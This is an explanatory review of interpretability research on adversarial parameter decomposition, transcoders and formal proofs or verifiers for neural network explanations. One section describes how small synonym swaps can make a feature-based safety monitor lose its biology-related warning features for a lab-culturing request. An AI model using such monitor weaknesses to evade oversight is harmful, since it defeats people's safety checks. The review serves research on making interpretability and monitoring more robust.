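For example, the first part of the mixed split reads the average of the two numbers and writes it to both outputs. A matrix can have more of these parts than rows or columns, so the parts can overlap as features in superposition do.

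The new method also dropped the gradients. It defined a part's causal importance on an input as how much removing the part would change the output. Small auxiliary networks learned to predict this importance, and the training checked their predictions by removing the parts predicted to be unimportant by random amounts. A penalty on high importance values kept the auxiliary networks from predicting that every part was important. The method found the right parts in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

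### Removing unused parts in every combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the approach to a language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, comes mainly from researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. A separate transformer reads the model's activations and assigns every part an importance g, from 0 to 1, at every token. The part's strength is then multiplied by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1:

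m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

masked matrix = Σ m · u vᵀ

A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0.4 can drop to 40% of its strength, and a part with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. An extra term makes up any difference between the sum of the parts and the original matrix, which guarantees parameter-faithfulness. The extra term's importance is always 0, so the model should also work without it.

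Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if the output stays about the same for every permitted combination of masks. It would be easier to ask only that the output survive the removal of all the unimportant parts together. To see why that is too weak, take a network with a single weight of 2 and split the weight into three parts:

2 = 2 + 5 − 5

Removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so both count as unimportant under the weaker test. But if we remove only the −5, the network multiplies its input by 7. Both parts count as important under the stricter test because removing either one alone changes the output. Every input then needs three parts instead of one, so training discourages this split.

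No one can try every combination of thousands of masks. Random masks catch the 5 and the −5 easily, but they can miss errors spread over many parts. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each affect an output on some input, 50 of them by 0.1 and 50 by −0.1. Their total effect is zero when all of them are on or all are off, and typically about 0.3 with random masks. But keeping the positive ones and removing the negative ones gives 5, about 17 times as much.

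Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, which adjusts the masks step by step in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the original model. Training uses both random and adversarial masks. They found that training without the adversary produced decompositions in which some permitted masks made the predictions worse than random guessing.

Two penalties keep the description short. One is on the total importance, and the other is slightly larger for one part that is important half the time than for two parts that are each important a quarter of the time. The second penalty encourages splitting parts that do two unrelated jobs. The researchers had noticed such parts in some earlier decompositions, where a single part did one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

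### Results on a small language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, of which the researchers decomposed about 28 million. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Training could use up to 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 stayed live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each position in a text, an average of 205 parts, about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

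The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. The last column of this table shows how far through its own training the original model was when it had the same loss as the decomposed one:

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All parts fully on, without the extra term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

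A rise of 0.23 nats returns the model's loss to where it was after an eighth of its training. The 205 parts reproduce most of what the model learned early but miss much of what it learned later.

The adversarial results depend heavily on how long the adversary searches:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
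| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, even though the adversary has changed only what the importance values allow. By the researchers' own definition, the decomposition is not mechanistically faithful. They say it is less robust than they would like and could probably be made much more robust.

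Other tests still confirmed some of what the parts suggested about the model. Several attention heads in the second layer attend to the previous token. One query part and one key part, both spread over many heads, seemed to be responsible. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part made little difference.

The adversary also changed which circuits looked complete. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 55%. When the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would make this prediction with everything else off, they found 14. Removing two of these from the original model reduced the probability to 5%, so the model does use at least some of the set. But when an adversary could turn other parts back on, the 14 parts failed completely. For the same prediction one step earlier, after "< u", a search for a set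 that could withstand an adversary kept 162 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most other methods of finding circuits, which have no adversary. That seems a fair criticism of claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter, but it applies less to claims that a circuit is sufficient by itself, as the 14 parts were.

The researchers also varied the number of parts available during training. The number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even with eight times as many available, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. So the decomposition doesn't seem to divide mechanisms more finely just because more parts are available.

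Runs with different random starts still produced different parts. When the researchers matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The vectors that the parts read and write matched better, at about 0.5, but features from single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the extra requirements narrow the endless choice of exact splits but still allow more than one.

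### The comparison with transcoders

The researchers replaced all four feed-forward layers of the model with either their own parts or transcoders and measured the rise in loss. For a given number of active units, their parts raised the loss less under all three ways of counting units. But they had trained their parts to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When they trained transcoders on the final output as well, their parts no longer had a clear lead.

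In a model full of transcoders, each one can receive either the original model's signals or signals that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A stand-in that does what the original layer does should work about equally well with both. This table shows the rise in loss for single-layer transcoders and for the decomposition:

| Stand-in | Tested on original signals | Tested on signals with errors |
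|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original signals | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on signals with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat the decomposition in the conditions they were trained for and failed badly in the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers. The decomposition was stable, as one would expect of a faithful description, but it also had an advantage because its training had already removed parts from random selections of matrices, under conditions much like those in both tests.

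### Editing the weights by hand

If a part does what its description claims, a researcher should be able to rewrite it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six parts in the third layer that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but had little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced what it writes, u, with a vector that raises the logit of the letter "o":

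new matrix = old matrix − u vᵀ + u_new vᵀ

The model should then turn emoticons into surprised faces, like ":o", and otherwise behave as before. A simple rule about colons couldn't do this, because most colons aren't part of emoticons. The edit did raise the probability of "o" in the right places.

The researchers compared the side effects of the hand edit with those of a standard form of fine-tuning that learns a small change to the same matrix. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers call their investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked, because they looked for a task that had its own small set of parts.

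This edit tests what the part reads. If v had responded to colons in general, the edit would have put an "o" after many of them. The edit is weaker evidence of what the part did originally, because the researchers replaced the original u with one already known to favour "o". The same edit might work with a good emoticon detector found by any other method.

### Combining explanations from different inputs

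Bushnaq and colleagues defend their strict demand mainly on the grounds that it lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, and its data contains only the inputs 1 and 3. We could split the weight like this:

2 = 2 + 2 − 2

We then declare the first part important only for input 1, the second only for input 3, and the third never. The first part alone gives the right output for 1, and the second alone gives the right output for 3. Each explanation is short and exact, and the parts add up to the original weight. But if we combine the two explanations, the weight becomes 4 and both outputs are wrong.

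The same trick works on any network. We can invent a part for each training example that gives the right output on that example, then add a final part that makes the total correct. The result is a lookup table of the training data. We could make it without looking inside the network, and we would learn nothing from it about new inputs.

The stricter test rejects this. For the input 1, the second part is supposed to be unimportant, so the output should be the same whether it is on or off, and it isn't. If a decomposition passes, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets of parts that explain inputs x₁ and x₂, then both sets together still work for each input:

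f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂ together)

A researcher could then build up from explaining single texts to explaining a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. It is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for this. The adversary's worst masks ruin the model, but combining explanations activates particular sets of parts, which may do much less damage. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future adversaries target those sets by focusing on the parts that matter for other texts in the same batch.

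### When the test is too strict

The researchers don't want complete robustness either. The 100 small effects of 0.1 and −0.1 might be a flaw in the decomposition, but they might also be interference from mechanisms that are idle on this input. Their total is harmless as long as the positive and negative effects roughly cancel. An adversary that can choose a different combination of effects for every input will always find one that doesn't cancel, so even a description that got every mechanism right would fail the test.

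Bushnaq and colleagues try to separate flaws from noise by making the adversary use the same settings on many inputs. If each of the 100 effects has the same sign across inputs, removing the negative ones does damage on every input. If the signs are random, a choice that produces an error of 5 on one input typically produces an error of about 0.5 on another.

The researchers' own results limit this defence. The adversary that reached a KL divergence of 40.2 had to use one setting for 128 texts at once, so noise specific to a single text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also concede that idle mechanisms have some effect on the output, and that a description without them is only "*mostly* mechanistically faithful".

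They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone might make, and on which inputs. For example, a researcher who wants a model to forget some biology would remove the parts that matter only in biology texts, and would need the model to behave normally on everything else. That choice is very unlikely to be the worst possible one for some unrelated text. This argument is reasonable for editing, but someone worried about hostile inputs can't rely on bad combinations being rare.

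Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, aim the decomposition at the mechanisms behind one kind of behaviour, so it doesn't have to account for the whole model equally well. They keep the adversarial masks but train on a chosen kind of text alongside other text, and penalise importance twice as strongly on the other text.

### Whether removability is the right test

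Removing unused parts can only separate mechanisms that are sometimes unused. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers agreed that the method would have trouble telling apart many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token. The layer whose inputs all look like (3, 1) has the same problem. The method can still find a mechanism that is almost always active, as it did with attention to the previous token, but it has less evidence for separating that mechanism from others.

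Two different descriptions can also tie on this test. In the network that returns A OR B, where A and B both copy the input, a description that calls A important and B unimportant passes because the output is right whatever we do to B. The description would also pass with A and B swapped, and the penalty on importance discourages calling both important.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object more broadly in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They argue that the model's activations should determine how to split the weights, because activations show what information is present when a part is in use. Their method learns activation features and weight parts together, so that each feature switches one part on or off. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas the adversarial method uses the model's final output, which may be dozens of layers later.

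They compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. In one test, a language model saw four texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In another, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature, compared with removing random parts (a score of 1 means no better than random):

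| Model | Odd one out, adversarial method | Odd one out, Cao and colleagues' method | Confined edits, adversarial method | Confined edits, Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's parts were no easier, or barely easier, to describe than chance would predict. Bushnaq and colleagues had found their parts about as easy to describe as ordinary transcoder features when they ignored importance values below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same cutoff, but the method still did poorly on the larger models. They also tried training a transcoder with two added objectives, removability and matching the original weights. This generally made the transcoder worse, so they left both objectives out of their own method.

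These results are a serious warning about scaling, but they come from a rival's version of the method. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the penalty on importance is among the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models, though they report reaching the same conclusions with a version that adjusted the penalty automatically. They also judged the edits by their effects on activation features, which suits a method built around such features.

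The two groups also judge a part by different criteria. Cao and colleagues test whether the part is easy to describe and whether removing it has a narrow effect. A part could pass both tests and still belong to a description that fails when someone combines it with others. The memorising feature in Olah's toy transcoder would have been very easy to describe, but it matched nothing in the original layer.

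## Formal guarantees: proving how wrong a description can be

A proof covers every case in a stated range, including any damaging combinations of parts that an adversary's search can miss. To turn a description of a network into a proof about it, a researcher has to bound the effect of everything the description leaves out.

Suppose the network that returns the larger of a and b takes only whole numbers from 0 to 99. Running it on all 10,000 pairs would prove that it always works. Someone who understands the network can prove this by checking only two cases: either h is zero and the output is a, or h is b − a and the output is b.

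Suppose the trained network also adds a small term that nobody understands, and we round its output to the nearest whole number. If we can prove that the term is always between -0.3 and 0.3, the rounded answer is still right for all 10,000 pairs. If the best limit we can prove without too much computation is 0.6 in either direction, we can't guarantee any of the answers, even if the term actually stays between -0.1 and 0.1.

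### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to return the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible lists.

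The models give larger numbers higher attention scores and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. In the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. If the other three numbers are 38, the 40 gets about 80%. The order of the list and the direct route from the last number to the output have little effect.

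Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, along with a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. The second is the record of running the program on a particular model. The second part is much longer, so the researchers measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

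The longest proof needs no understanding of the model, because the program runs it on all 16.8 million lists. The first shortcut relies on a head's output being a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, a mixture of other numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them would alone. A proof that the model is right on 12, 30, 50, 7 therefore only needs to check simpler lists such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million.

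To shorten the proof further, the researchers put limits on different parts of the model separately, which can make the overall limit much less accurate. Suppose one part contributes −5 or 5, depending on the largest number in the list, and another contributes the opposite, give or take 0.1. The true total is never below −0.1, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −10.1. Someone who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number can move its average for each largest number into the first part. The separate lower limits then add up to −0.1.

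| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Limit parts separately, moving averages | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Limit parts separately, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column gives Gross and colleagues' estimate of how many values someone would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were true. Shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained, but they also proved less.

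A better interpretation should improve this trade between proof length and accuracy, because it lets the researcher skip more cases and leaves a smaller remainder to put a limit on. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this among proofs that reduced the whole score table to a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. When a model followed that pattern more closely, a proof of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy.

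A false interpretation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program's answer is a valid lower limit whatever the researcher believes about the model. In causal scrubbing, though, a false hypothesis can get a perfect score. A high guarantee is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short, since running the model on every list gives the best possible guarantee. A low guarantee may mean that the interpretation is poor, or only that nobody has found the right mathematical trick.

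### Errors without structure

The score table in these models is the product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the finished table with one simple pattern and introduce only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

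They call the cause structureless errors, meaning leftovers that look like noise and follow no known pattern. Suppose 100 signals each have an error of 1 or −1, at random. Each unit in the next stage adds up all 100 signals, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Most of the errors cancel, and the unit's own error is typically about 1. But a researcher who knows only the sizes of the weights and errors has to allow for all 100 errors pointing the same way, which gives 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10. The gap widens with every further stage of the same kind:

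| Stages | Typical actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 |

Multiplying the three stages' weight matrices together first would show that the weights largely cancel too, and would lower the limit to about 8. But a short proof is supposed to avoid that kind of work, and the matrices can't be combined this way if a nonlinear step such as ReLU comes between the stages.

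Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, a person could understand everything worth understanding in a network and still be unable to write a short proof. Interference weights raise the same problem, because a proof about a model has to bound their combined effect even if a description of the model treats them as noise.

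### Feed-forward layers and group operations

The models that find the largest number have no feed-forward layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a feed-forward layer. The paper's main model adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the layer and what comes out, but had checked the step between by running every input.

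Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, which is the area under a curve. For an angle φ running from −π to π, the integral is:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of four frequencies the model learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the estimate of the area, and its weights determine the rectangle's position and width.

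This makes it possible to bound the error without running the network on any inputs. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so a rectangle 0.05 wide whose height matches the curve at its midpoint is off by at most 0.05 anywhere along its width. Adding up these bounds for all the neurons gives a bound on the total error that holds for every input.

The guaranteed maximum error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, which Yip and colleagues didn't know how to account for with little computation. Their guarantee supports the description of the layer as a rough integrator, but it limits only the layer's approximation error and doesn't establish how many additions the model gets right.

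In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee of accuracy. Their main networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs are possible. Two other teams had already proposed different explanations of similar networks.

The proof uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It then calculates the correct answer's lead over every other answer in this version, and bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 3 and no logit can differ by more than 1, the correct answer must still lead by at least 1 in the real network. The idealised network treats all pairs symmetrically, so its lead is the same for every pair and only has to be calculated once.

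This took a third as long as running every pair, and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone, which favours their own explanation in the networks where the proof worked. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the limits may be too loose.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recommend compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, because the proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. They also say that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise. Jaburi has direct experience with the method from working on the group networks.

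### Changing one word

Another approach is to leave most of a large model unexplained and prove something about a stand-in for one of its layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this for transcoders and for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the residual stream from a few active features. Ladner and Althoff used GPT-2 small and four newer open-weight models with 1 billion to 2.6 billion parameters.

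They first tested whether a stand-in's most active features survive a small change in wording. They picked a word in a sentence, replaced one earlier word with a synonym, and recorded the activations at the picked word. The different synonyms gave a range for each activation number, and the ranges together form a box. They then searched the box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 most active features.

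Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, it fell to 0.27, meaning that eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list. For the other stand-ins, overlap in the worst layers was between 0.37 and 0.70. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range was 0.05 to 0.38.

Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request to describe how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, four of the eight most active features on the word "culture" concerned biology. They built a box from swaps such as "somebody" for "someone" and found a point in it where all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have no biological warning at that point.

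But the box contains more than the activations of the sentences that define it. If two sentences produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), even if no sentence produces it. So neither this example nor the figure of 0.27 shows that an actual synonym has such a large effect. The search found weak points close to the activations of real sentences. That is a reason to worry about such features, but it isn't a working attack in text.

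### Bounding the gap between a layer and its stand-in

A search finds bad cases but can't show that there are no worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore define a stand-in as δ-equivalent to a layer if no output number can differ by more than δ anywhere in the box:

|layer(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ, for every h in the box and every output number

For an autoencoder, which is supposed to return its own input, h itself takes the place of layer(h).

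The proof comes from a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output over a whole set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff combine the layer and the stand-in into a single network that gives both the same input and subtracts one output from the other. The verifier carries the box through this network step by step. It can handle linear steps exactly. At a nonlinear step, it replaces the curve with a straight band wide enough to contain it.

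For example, suppose the layer computes ReLU(x), the stand-in computes ReLU(x − 0.1), and x can be anything from −1 to 1. The true difference is never more than 0.1. If we find each output's range separately, we get 0 to 1 for the layer and 0 to 0.9 for the stand-in, which guarantees only that they differ by at most 1. Straight bands reflect that both outputs rise with x, which lowers the limit to about 0.6. If x can only be between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs are straight lines and the limit is exactly 0.1. The limit is never smaller than the true difference, but it gets looser as the range of x grows.

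The stand-in's true worst-case difference lies between the largest difference found by searching for bad points and the upper bound the verifier proves. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the guaranteed δ was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing caused in the residual stream. The guaranteed δ was much larger at later layers. The searches also found larger differences there, so the looseness of the verifier's bounds can't fully explain the increase.

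Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible differences. This cut the guaranteed δ by about 90%, but it was still about 50 for a typical sentence, even though the box typically extended only about 0.7 in each direction. When the box extended only 0.01 in each direction, retraining made the guarantee worse, raising the typical δ from 11 to 30. The researchers attributed this to a known trade-off in which training for robustness somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

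A small δ over a wide enough box would be useful evidence. It would rule out the memorising feature in Olah's toy transcoder, which went wrong close to the repeated example. But it wouldn't show that the mechanisms match, because the two networks that return the larger number by different steps would pass on every box with δ = 0.

### How many features certainly stay

The same calculation gives the lowest and highest values each feature can have in the box. A feature certainly stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test.

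That number is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every rival feature could reach its highest value at the same time. It also partly reflects a change in the autoencoder. Retraining reduced the average number of active features on an ordinary input from 74 to 14, so a list of 20 must often include some that aren't active.

Ladner and Althoff think the model itself is a likely cause of the instability, because GPT-2's own prediction of the next token changed on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should change when the model does. This is a fair point, but the prediction stayed the same on the other 79%, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The overlap is also useful only if δ is small, since a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap but give no information about the model.

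Each guarantee also covers only one layer. The researchers built a separate box for each layer from recorded activations. They didn't prove that every paraphrase of a sentence produces activations inside that box. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

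### Circuits that come with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to choose circuits in small image classifiers. They joined the full network to a copy in which only the circuit runs normally, and used the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. Starting with the whole network, they tried removing one neuron or filter at a time, and kept a removal only if the verifier could prove that the outputs stayed close for every input in a small region around the chosen images.

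They compared this with an otherwise identical search that tested each removal on sampled inputs. The certified circuits were correct throughout the region in every case, as the method requires. Most of the ordinary circuits were not:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Time, ordinary | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
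| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

A few extra components were therefore enough to make the circuits reliable near the chosen images. The expense was in finding out which ones.

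In these tests, Hadad and colleagues set the removed parts to zero. They also certified circuits to work with every combination of values that the removed parts could take on inputs in a region, rather than with one chosen replacement value. This bears on the problem that a circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation. Circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation met this condition only 33% to 63% of the time. The condition is easier to meet in a small region, where the removed parts may hardly change.

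A verifier can also help to show that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that combines six units with XOR:

output = x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. XORing any value with itself gives zero, so the output is always x₂. The first three units form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But the second and third units cancel, so removing both leaves a correct circuit with only one unit. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore stop too early.

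The researchers proved that this can't happen if adding parts to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. They also showed that, under a technical condition, requiring both of their guarantees ensures this property, as long as the region for the removed parts includes the region for the inputs. A stricter definition of a correct circuit can therefore make the search more trustworthy, but there can still be more than one answer. In the XOR example, the first unit alone is a correct circuit, and so are the second and fourth together, and neither circuit has a part that can be removed.

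To find the minimum size of a correct circuit, they looked for small groups of parts such that every correct circuit must include at least one part from each group. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that minimum size, so no smaller correct circuit could exist.

### What a proof covers

Each of these guarantees holds for a stated set of inputs and a stated property. Gross and colleagues proved how often their models are right on lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, with every list equally likely. The proof doesn't apply to lists of five. Hadad and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible input near certain images, but not inputs further away.

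The property also needs an exact definition. Researchers choose toy tasks partly because "the largest number in the list" is exactly defined, unlike "a harmless answer". Ladner and Althoff could work with real language models because they compared a stand-in with the model's own layer, which requires no definition of a right answer. For the same reason, their guarantee doesn't cover whether the model behaves well. They also point out that a faithful stand-in may have no feature for something unsafe, so a person reading its features might never see it.

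The other limit is computation. Exact verification is so hard in the worst case that verifiers for larger networks rely on approximations, which get looser with each nonlinear step. Verifying a single layer is manageable. Ladner and Althoff needed about 1.4 minutes per layer for each sentence on a laptop, and they also got looser guarantees for an autoencoder with 131,072 features. Connecting the layers is harder, because the error bound for one layer becomes the starting point for the next.

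Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst case when there is no reason to expect errors to line up. In the example with 100 signals, that would give an error of about 1 after three stages instead of 1,000. The estimate would be far more informative about ordinary inputs, but it would no longer be a guarantee, and an attacker who chooses the input may be able to make the errors line up.
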